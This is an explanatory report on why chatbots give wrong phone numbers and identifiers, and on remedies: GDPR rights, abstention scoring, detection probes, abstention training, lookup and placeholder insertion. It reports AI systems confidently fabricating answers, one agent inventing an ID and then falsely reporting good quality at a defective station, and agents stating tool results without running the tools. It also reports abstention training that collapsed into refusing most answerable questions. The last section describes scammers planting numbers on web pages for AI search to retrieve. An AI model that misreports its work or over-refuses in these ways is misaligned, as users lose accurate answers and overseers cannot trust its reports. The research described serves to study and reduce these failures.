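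Chatbots almost certainly did not produce Fernando's number by picking digits uniformly at random. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, so the prefix 6 alone allows 100 million numbers. If chatbots had sent ten million people to random numbers with that prefix during those three months, the chance that at least one line would receive eight or more of them would be about 1 in 44,000. This calculation assumes that chatbot errors caused all eight of Fernando's contacts, although he could not confirm the source of every one.

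A bias toward certain digits would make such repetition much more likely. If the most likely digit at each of the eight positions after the 6 had only a 30% chance of being chosen, the model would still produce the number made up of those digits about once in 15,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 million if all digits were equally likely. Hernández-Orallo's explanation therefore does not require an extreme bias. It also accounts for the variety of businesses, which a single former owner of the line would not.

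This explanation fits the ChatGPT case less well, because it requires Google's and OpenAI's models to favor the same nine digits. Models do share some tendencies. Qué!'s *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026), a Spanish news article, reports that AI systems keep inventing the same people, such as "Elena Vaquez" and "Marcus Chen". But a first name and a surname involve far fewer choices than nine digits, and in tests with random numbers, different models have favored different numbers.

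If both companies' systems had used the same web page, that would explain the match. Radar Digital reports that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is slight evidence that no such page is still online. But the page could have been an old directory that disappeared after the models trained on it. It seems unlikely that a fraudster planted the number, because they would gain nothing by sending customers to Fernando.

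Both researchers could be partly right. The models may have memorized the number from a few old commercial pages and then used it as a default for Spanish businesses whose numbers they did not know. That would explain both the variety of callers and the match between companies, but no direct evidence supports it, so the origin of Fernando's number remains open. A good next test would be to ask Gemini Flash, with search off, for the numbers of invented Spanish shops, especially if the tester also counted near misses.

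### Getting a number corrected or removed

The remedy for a wrong number depends on where it came from. If a model retrieved the number from a page, the number's owner can ask the website to correct it and search engines to drop the old copy. If the model memorized the number, the developer can block it in answers and remove it from the training data for future models. If the model invented it, there may be no record to delete, so the main remedy is to filter it out of answers.

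A phone number is easier to filter than a false claim about a person, because the developer only has to block one string in a few formats. But the developer must keep some record of the number to block it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have offered online forms for reporting personal information in their chatbots' answers. A request should include the question that produced the number, the date and a screenshot. It should ask the company to stop giving out the number for any business, because correcting the pharmacy's entry would not have stopped the calls about bicycles.

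A form may not be the fastest route. The messages to Price stopped after he contacted Meta, though the timing does not prove that the company blocked his number. He also contacted Meta as a reporter from a national publication, which few people can do. Radar Digital does not report whether Fernando had sent a request.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people several rights that apply here:

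| Article | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from |
| 16 | Have inaccurate data corrected |
| 17 | Have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful use |
| 21 | Object to some uses of their data, including those based on the company's "legitimate interests" |
| 77 | Complain to a data protection authority |

Companies must normally respond within one month and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. The full three months is as long as the period in which Fernando received his eight contacts. Rueda (2026) points out in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* that the next step in Spain would be a complaint to the national data protection agency.

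An Article 15 request is also useful for tracing a wrong number, because the company must provide any available information about the source of data it did not collect from the person. If the company replies that it has none, the model may have invented the number, or the company may be unable to trace what its model learned from a particular page.

Reports differ on whether such rights cover public data used in training, partly because the answer depends on the country. California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information. The GDPR has no such general exception, so a phone number posted online in 2015 is still personal data. Article 14 of the GDPR also requires companies that obtain data indirectly to tell people, where applicable, that it came from publicly accessible sources.

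It is less clear whether a trained model itself contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so people's data rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was less categorical in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge case by case whether a model meets that standard.

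The Board's test makes evidence of memorization legally important. If a model reliably completes a page with someone's real phone number, it is hard to argue that the model is anonymous. An invented number that happens to be someone's is weaker evidence against anonymity, because that person's data may never have been in the training set. But when the chatbot presents that number as a pharmacy's, there is a good case that the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to the answer, because it still contains a real person's number.

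None of this guarantees that a company will retrain its model. As one possible safeguard, the Board suggests in its opinion that developers could let people report memorized data and explain how to reproduce it, so that the developer can try to remove it. The Board does not treat this as a duty in every case. If a model was trained unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer or order changes, and in serious cases order the developer to erase the training data or the model.

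Correction can also be technically difficult. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. A phone number should be easier to block, since a filter can remove it without hiding anything else about its owner.

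## Getting a model to say it does not know

A filter can block a wrong phone number only after someone has reported it. A model that declined to give numbers it had not stored would prevent the error. Training can make small models decline far more often, and in the best experiments they lose few correct answers. The results are much worse for obscure facts, which include most phone numbers.

### Why guessing pays

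Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a model with one chance in eight million of guessing a bakery's phone number has a higher expected score if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for declining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with some invented details. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

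Their remedy is to add a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.) If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is:

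c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t, so a model scores highest by declining whenever c is below t.

Suppose a model has a phone number that is 30% likely to be right, and the threshold is 0.9. The expected score for giving the number is 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0, so the model should decline. Other cases work out as follows:

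| Chance that the number is right | No penalty (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 million | just above 0 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model must be about 99% confident in each digit of a ten-digit number to be 90% confident in the whole number, because the probabilities for each digit multiply.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. A threshold of 50% may be enough for a UUID, but a phone number needs 90% or more because a wrong one can disturb a stranger.

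Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model scores higher under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so nobody can say which is better. If the threshold is stated, one model could be best at every threshold, and testers could check its behavior by comparing its error rates across thresholds.

### Estimating the chance of an error

The rule is only useful if a system can estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The most direct evidence is the probability that the model gave each digit as it wrote the number. Low probabilities on the last digits usually mean that the model is guessing, because a phone number has only a few formats. These probabilities are hard to interpret for a sentence, because a model that has stored a fact can still spread its probability over several wordings.

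High probabilities are less informative because chat training can give a model strong preferences for certain numbers, so an invented digit can have as high a probability as a memorized one. People who use a chatbot through an app can't see these probabilities.

Users can ask the same question several times in fresh sessions and see whether the number changes. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried a more elaborate version of this on references. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

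The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. In the direct version, they asked ten times whether the reference existed. In the indirect version, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, then had the model compare the lists of authors. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts.

Both methods were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen invented item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For GPT-4, the indirect questions scored 0.88 and the best direct question scored 0.89. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining direct and indirect questions gave the best results for every model.

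Indirect questions fail to expose an invented reference when its title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and gave the same two authors all three times it was asked, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model has stored its title but not its authors.

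Both problems would be worse with phone numbers. A model might give a bakery's street and owner consistently because it learned them from a page that left out the phone number. Asking the model whose number 555-0174 is would test whether it connects the number to the bakery. But if models are as bad at working backwards from phone numbers as GPT-4o was from phenotype codes, this test would also reject nearly all the correct numbers.

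### What a model states about its confidence

A system can also ask the model how confident it is, but the answers tend to be coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained to report its confidence using other researchers' method. They found that it used only multiples of 0.1, so a developer who set a threshold of 95% would get the same result as with 100%.

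Confident wording is not good evidence that a model knows the answer, either. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that were impossible or involved things that did not exist. Of the responses that went along with such a request, 66% were confident fabrications.

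Models that made fewer of these errors hedged more often. The three most reliable models attached a warning to 29% of their errors, compared with only 4% for the two oldest. In these cases, the model pointed out a problem but gave the fabricated detail anyway. A warning next to a phone number is a good reason to check it, but a number without a warning may still be wrong.

### Reading the model's internal activity

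The internal signals that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names can also be used to detect fabrications, even if they do not make the model decline to answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, which works while the model is still writing.

The researchers first had models write long answers to thousands of prompts, including requests for references and questions about court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labeled each name, date, citation or similar item as supported or not. These labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

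The researchers used the labels to train a probe, a small formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one token, near the end of its processing. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Each item's score is the highest score among its tokens. This should suit phone numbers, because the model may have a good basis for the area code and guess only the last digits.

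A stronger version also trains small adjustments to the model itself. The AUC scores for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test | Agreement across samples | Simple probe | Probe with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On the long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented items when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the real ones.

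Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer as soon as any token's score passed a limit, and to replace it with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B without the probe attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the limit made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider too many to lose for practical use.

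The probe's training labels mark invented items, and Obeso and colleagues warn that it may miss false links between real ones. Giving the florist's real phone number as the bakery's would be such an error. The main results also combine all kinds of item, so they don't show how well the probe detects invented numbers in particular.

A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not usually give to customers. A customer could instead run the finished text through an open model with its own probe. In tests across five models, this usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02–0.04. Probes did worse when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because the smaller model reading it lacked some of the facts. An open model that never learned a shop's phone number has little basis for judging whether another model got it right.

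### When the wrong number never changes

All these signals get weaker when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this with science and trivia questions and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUC scores across models and question sets:

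| Signal | Wrong answers that varied | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement did poorly largely because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The drop for token probabilities and probes is more worrying, because those methods do not rely on repeated sampling.

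Self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked, may make up a larger share of errors in larger models. In two model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors did not. Asking the same question five times would therefore catch a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small model's.

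A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Someone who gets a phone number from one chatbot can check it by asking another company's chatbot. Matching answers still don't prove that the number is right. Both Gemini and ChatGPT gave out the Spanish engineer's number, and two chatbots that search the web can find the same planted page.

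### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to train a model to decline to answer is to show it examples. Researchers ask the model each training question many times. If it never gets the answer right, they replace the correct answer with "I don't know" and train the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called refusal fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scored 1 point, declining scored 0 and an error scored −1, so answering had a better expected score than declining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

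The table shows the change in each model's results per 100 questions, averaged over four sets of factual questions, without search:

| Model and training | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal fine-tuning | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal fine-tuning | 50.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 4.1 |

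Reinforcement learning clearly gave the better tradeoff, but it still left Llama with wrong answers to 20.5% of the questions. The models also lost a larger share of their correct answers on questions that were hard for them. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Requests for small firms' phone numbers are probably similar, since the model starts with few correct answers and could lose a large share of them.

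Fine-tuning a model to refuse some questions can also make it refuse others that it could answer before. When Wei and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on school mathematics, it declined 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell to 2.4% from 83.0% before training. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 84.6%.

The reward for declining has a large effect. In a version of the experiment where Llama could use retrieved documents, raising this reward from 0 to 0.5 prevented another 3.6 errors per 100 questions but also lost 6.1 correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which used a different reward, reports a similar pattern. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions on a test about less popular subjects, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

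Sometimes this kind of training goes wrong and the model declines almost everything. According to *KARL* (2026), the problem starts early in training, when most groups of trial answers contain only errors and refusals. In those groups, training always favors the refusals. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, they all get the same score and the model has nothing more to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Training on phone numbers would be especially prone to this collapse, because a model that has not stored a number will almost never earn a point by guessing.

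### Training a model to follow a threshold

A single fixed penalty for wrong answers can't suit both a pub quiz question and a request for a hospital's phone number. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trained a model on Kalai and colleagues' instruction, with a random confidence threshold for each question. The model made fewer errors overall, but it was no more cautious at high thresholds than at low ones.

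He and colleagues found a likely reason. The usual training method rescales the scores within each group of trial answers. If half the answers in a group are wrong and half are refusals, the rescaled scores are −1 and +1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the model gets almost no information about the size of the penalty. They removed this rescaling and gradually shrank the scores at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training.

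As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting model, based on Qwen3-4B, went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the 90% target. If these averages cover all questions equally, the higher threshold avoided about 16 errors per 100 questions but lost about 14 correct answers.

The results most relevant to identifiers were poor. They come from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. A larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, almost the same as a version trained only to give correct answers. The new training made the model decline more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions mostly come from missing facts, so the model has little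 basis for distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

### How often current models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models gain a point for each correct answer, lose one for each error and get nothing for declining to answer. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

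The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined, not as a share of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, so its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error:

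| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −130 |

These scores take each model's answers as they are. A model that received the threshold in its instructions might decline more often.

The best models have improved greatly in a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero on the original version of the test. The newer version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

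A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without search, the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### A blanket rule or a confidence threshold

Instead of estimating its confidence, a model can follow a blanket rule never to give a contact detail or identifier from memory. It would decline, point to the organization's website, or search for the information. The rule is easy to explain and test, and it stops errors that a confidence threshold would miss because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

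A model that refuses to give any contact details or identifiers also withholds those it has stored well, such as a national emergency number or the name of a popular software package. Confidence-based abstention has a milder form of this problem. In *PhantomBench*, models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

Whether a model should give the identifiers that pass a detector or decline to give any depends on how often it would be right without either rule. Suppose the detector blocks 72% of wrong identifiers and 10% of right ones, as Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe did with long factual answers. If the threshold is 90%, each wrong identifier loses 9 points, and using the detector scores better than declining everything only if the model would otherwise be right at least 74% of the time.

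GPT-4o's results for biological codes fall on both sides of that line. It gave the right gene symbol 95.3% of the time, so out of 100 symbols the detector would let through about 86 right ones and 1 wrong one. It gave the right phenotype code only 8.8% of the time, so out of 100 codes the detector would let through about 8 right ones and 26 wrong ones. A stricter limit would stop more wrong codes but also more right ones. These estimates assume that the probe works as well on codes as on names and dates, which may be optimistic.

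It therefore makes sense to set the rule by type of identifier. A model can give gene symbols and well-known package names from memory, subject to a confidence threshold. For phenotype codes, PubMed numbers and the phone numbers of small firms, a blanket rule against giving them from memory is safer. Developers can add a short, maintained list of exceptions for emergency numbers and crisis lines, where a refusal could do serious harm.

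There is some direct evidence on identifiers for both approaches. Naser's models followed a blanket rule against citing anything, and GPT-4 did best on polling places by linking to official websites. Agrawal and colleagues ran the closest test of confidence-based methods, but they checked whether titles were real, not whether a DOI belonged to the right paper. The training experiments used general knowledge, science and mathematics questions, so they can only suggest how a model trained the same way would handle a request for a phone number.

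## Looking the identifier up instead of recalling it

A model that declines to answer leaves the customer without a phone number. If it can search the web or a database, it can copy the number from the result instead of recalling it. Models with search invent far fewer web addresses than models working from memory. A lookup can still go wrong in several ways, some of which ordinary software can rule out.

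### The steps of a lookup

Suppose a customer asks for Harrow Lane Bakery's phone number. The model first has to start a search by writing a request that the surrounding software recognizes, with a query such as "Harrow Lane Bakery phone". The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input as whole pages, short extracts or a database record. The model then has to pick the right number from that text and write it out.

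After looking up an identifier, the model still writes the number one token at a time. The correct digits are now in its input, so they should get very high probabilities, but nothing forces the model to reproduce them.

How good the answer can be depends on the source:

| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Widest, including many obscure firms | Mixed, because old pages stay online for years | Anyone who can publish a page |
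| Maintained directory | Only what its operator or contributors have added | Depends on how often they update it | The operator, and sometimes the public |
| The entity's own website or database | One entity, and some small firms have no website | Usually the best, though firms forget to update pages | The entity, or someone who breaks in |

A directory can cover one kind of identifier much better than another. In July 2026, *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) checked 4,397 pairs of research articles and software against Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit. Wikidata had entries for 44.7% of the articles but only 1.9% of the software. The comparison matched software mainly by web address, so it may have missed a few entries that lacked one.

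An official record can also be wrong. The same project found publisher metadata that pointed to a different, related record.

Even an entity's own website can show a false phone number. *Tech support scammers inject malicious phone numbers into big-name websites* (Goodin, 2025) describes scammers who bought Google ads that took people to a company's real website but made a scam phone number appear there. The trick relied on people arriving through the ad, so a program that opened the page at its ordinary address would probably not retrieve the scam number.

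### Answering without searching

A lookup can't help if the model never makes one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models with access to tools gave wrong answers, and measured what share of each model's wrong runs involved fabricated tool use, roughly a confident answer with no successful tool call behind it. The share ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at 38.5%.

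Much of the fault lay in the software around the models. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 of their wrong runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before the tool could run. The answer stated the model's prediction of the tool's result.

Developers can prevent this by stopping the model as soon as it requests a tool. The interface also affects how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called them in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Newer models can also skip the search, as GPT-5.3-chat usually did in the test of cited web addresses. For contact details, the software could run a search every time instead of leaving the decision to the model.

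### Mixing up two pages or two entities

Research on how models copy text suggests why they sometimes combine details from different pages. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, describe two ways a model can copy a string. It can keep track of its position and fetch the character at the same position in the original, or it can look for an earlier place where the last few characters it wrote appear and copy whatever came next. They trained small models on copying tasks and found signs of both methods in the models' internal activity.

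A model that copies by matching the last few characters can make mistakes when those characters occur in several places. Suppose the search results contain two files on the same website, "/2024/reports/flour.pdf" and "/2025/reports/sugar.pdf". The model starts copying the first address and writes "/2024/reports/". Because "/reports/" also occurs in the second address, the model may continue from there and write "/2024/reports/sugar.pdf", which matches neither file. Rao and colleagues suspected this kind of blending in Gemini's research agent, but nobody has confirmed it.

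The same slip has a different result with phone numbers. If a directory lists the florist at 555-0117 and the bakery at 555-0129, the model may write "555-01" for the bakery and then continue from the florist's line. Because both numbers start with those digits, the customer gets the florist's working number. One copying mechanism could therefore produce both invented web addresses and misattributed phone numbers.

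A model can also choose the wrong entity, perhaps because two shops have similar names, and then copy that entity's number perfectly.

Blending and miscopying may account for some of the 7% of phone numbers that Seer Interactive could not find on the pages cited for them.

### How accurately models copy

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well models copy. In June, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on copying lists of 200–500 measurements and strings made of only two symbols, each 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All five models made errors on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

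*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), however, found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 strings for each length and type. The models failed mainly on strings with long runs of the same letter, where they sometimes stopped too early or kept writing the letter long after they should have stopped.

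Repetition explains the difference. Wen and colleagues deliberately used repetitive strings. In a separate experiment with 1,000-symbol strings, accuracy fell as repetition increased. In a random string, the last few letters usually occur in only one place, so the model can easily find where to continue.

Most identifiers are short and have little repetition, so they should be easy to copy. If a model copied all 50 of the random 3,000-letter strings correctly, a total of 150,000 letters, its true error rate is probably below 1 in 50,000 letters, or about 1 in 1,400 for a 36-character UUID. An identifier padded with dozens of zeros would be riskier. These prompts also contained little besides the string, while a web page contains many other numbers.

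Finding a number in a long text can be harder than copying it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) hid a seven-digit number at different points in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored only 49.7 out of 100 on average. Adding a component designed for copying raised this to 54.8. In a version whose attention could reach back only 256 tokens at a time, the same component raised the score from 14.3 to 99.4. The models were small and the texts were up to 16 times longer than those in their pretraining, so larger commercial models should do much better than 49.7.

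A model could copy an identifier or web address exactly and still give one that doesn't work, if the string in the source is broken. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* found web addresses that had been cut at the end of a line in a PDF, and software identifiers that had run together.

### Invented IDs in tool calls

An agent often has to supply an identifier before it can look anything up. To use another program, it writes a tool call, a structured request with named fields. If a field requires a customer number or a machine ID that the agent doesn't have, it may make one up.

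*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 72 ordinary questions about production and quality in six simulated workplaces, mostly factories. When the model could write any text in the ID fields, it invented 31 IDs (43%). For example, it called a bonding station "BOND-1" when the correct ID was S4.

Most of the invented IDs caused no error message. The database returned an empty result, which the agent took to mean that there was no data or no problem. In a case that Chethan observed before the experiment, the agent reported excellent quality at the bonding station, which had the most defect reports on the line that week.

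The experiment's figures are not fully consistent. According to the text, 27 of the 31 invented IDs returned empty results, but the results table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31. Only 14 of the 72 questions got a correct result. The other 58 (81%) all failed if the table is right, but the text's version leaves 27 of them unaccounted for. The 43% rate of invented IDs also comes from a single model, so other models could do much better or worse.

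An agent may also invent a detail that only the user could know. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The agent chose Apple and added it. When the user later specified Zeta Corp, the agent added it but left Apple on the list.

Agents seldom ask for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who sometimes left out requirements, mostly on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Only 24% of all the agents' questions were about something the user had left out.

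An agent should ask the user for a missing detail when the user has it, such as the name of a company. A factory manager may not know a station's ID either, so the agent would do better to request a list of stations first.

Agents also have trouble recovering from a wrong value. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often corrected themselves after choosing the wrong tool, but tended to trust the result when a tool call contained a wrong argument. Larger models handled missing arguments and wrong field names better, but wrong values hardly better.

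Errors are easier to notice when the tool rejects an unknown ID. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 cases in which a coding agent's tool call relied on something that didn't exist. More than 85% involved wrong assumptions about files or the names available in Python, and a computer usually reports an error when a file does not exist. The agents still never retried 30.3% of the failed actions with correct information. When they did retry with correct information, recovery took a median of three steps.

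A database can help by returning an error instead of an empty result when an ID is unknown. Chethan's system rejects "BOND-1" and returns the list of valid IDs, so the agent can choose S4 and try again.

### Letting software insert the string

The simplest way to prevent copying errors is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, insert the identifier. The software gives each retrieved record a short label, and the model writes a placeholder such as "phone number from record 3". The software then replaces the placeholder with the number stored in that record.

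*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses this method to prepare test data for agents. The data files contain placeholders for details such as the current user's email address, and software fills them in from a database before each test. A chatbot could likewise write placeholders in its answers for software to fill in.

Guo and colleagues point out that some language models before today's chatbots had built-in mechanisms for selecting words from their input instead of rewriting them. Placeholders have the advantage that developers can use them with any model, without access to its internal workings.

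Insertion guarantees that the number in the answer exactly matches the number in the record, which rules out blending and miscopying. The software can also detect when the model refers to a record that doesn't exist, such as record 9 when there are only five.

Looking the identifier up does not guarantee that the model chose the right record or that the record is correct. The software can make a wrong choice easier to notice by inserting the name along with the number. A customer who asked for the bakery would probably notice the mistake if the florist's name appeared next to 555-0117.

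The guarantee also fails if the model generates a number instead of the placeholder, so the software should block any phone number in the answer that it did not insert.

### Restricting output to a list

Software can also prevent a model from writing anything that is not on a list of valid strings. Before the program picks each token, the software removes every token that could not continue a string on the list. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 100%:

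new probability = old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the list contains the florist's number (555-0117), the bakery's (555-0129) and a hardware store's (555-0150). The model has written "555-01" but has no information about the bakery's number. It gives the digit 7 a probability of 60% because it is inclined to invent 555-0174:

| Next digit | Before restriction | After restriction | Resulting number |
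|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 0% | None on the list |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | Florist |
| 2 | 15% | 37.5% | Bakery |
| 5 | 5% | 12.5% | Hardware store |

The restriction makes the correct answer more likely, but the customer would still get someone else's number 62.5% of the time. Every wrong number now belongs to a real business, whereas the most likely answer without the restriction was a number that might not be in service. A list of valid strings should therefore include an option such as "none of these".

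In Chethan's experiment with restricted output, the ID fields accepted only valid station IDs and other listed values, so Qwen3-32B could not invent an ID. The model could still have chosen a valid ID for the wrong station, but it got all 72 results right.

The task was fairly easy, though, because five of the six workplaces had only six stations, the other had 14, and the model received information about what each ID meant. Chethan expects models to choose equally well from longer lists but did not test this.

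*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the same limit. Its system rejects tools and arguments that don't exist, and found 322 of them in tests of ten models. But it can't distinguish a correct argument from a "borrowed" one, the paper's term for an argument that has a valid form but is wrong for the request.

A national phone directory is too long to include in a prompt, and restricting a model's output to the directory's millions of numbers would do little to help it choose the right one. It makes more sense to search the directory first and let the model choose from a few named results. The software can then insert the number from the chosen record, so the model never writes any digits.

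### When the retrieved number is planted

All these methods rely on the source being trustworthy, so they fail when scammers have planted a false customer service number in it. Most of the evidence on planted numbers comes from security firms, which benefit from drawing attention to the problem because they sell protection against such threats.

Aurascape, one of these firms, reported in December 2025 that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews had given scam phone numbers for airlines. According to Gizmodo, the scammers had posted the numbers on compromised government and university websites and on sites where anyone can post, such as YouTube and Yelp. They worded the posts to match questions customers were likely to ask. The products had retrieved the numbers and repeated them accurately, and Aurascape stressed that this was "not the model hallucinating a random phone number".

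Other firms have described similar tactics. ZeroFox found a false support number for a travel brand in a PDF on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* reports that some scammers target people looking for a number to report a fraud. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) reports that callers have lost money, though the summary is AI-generated.

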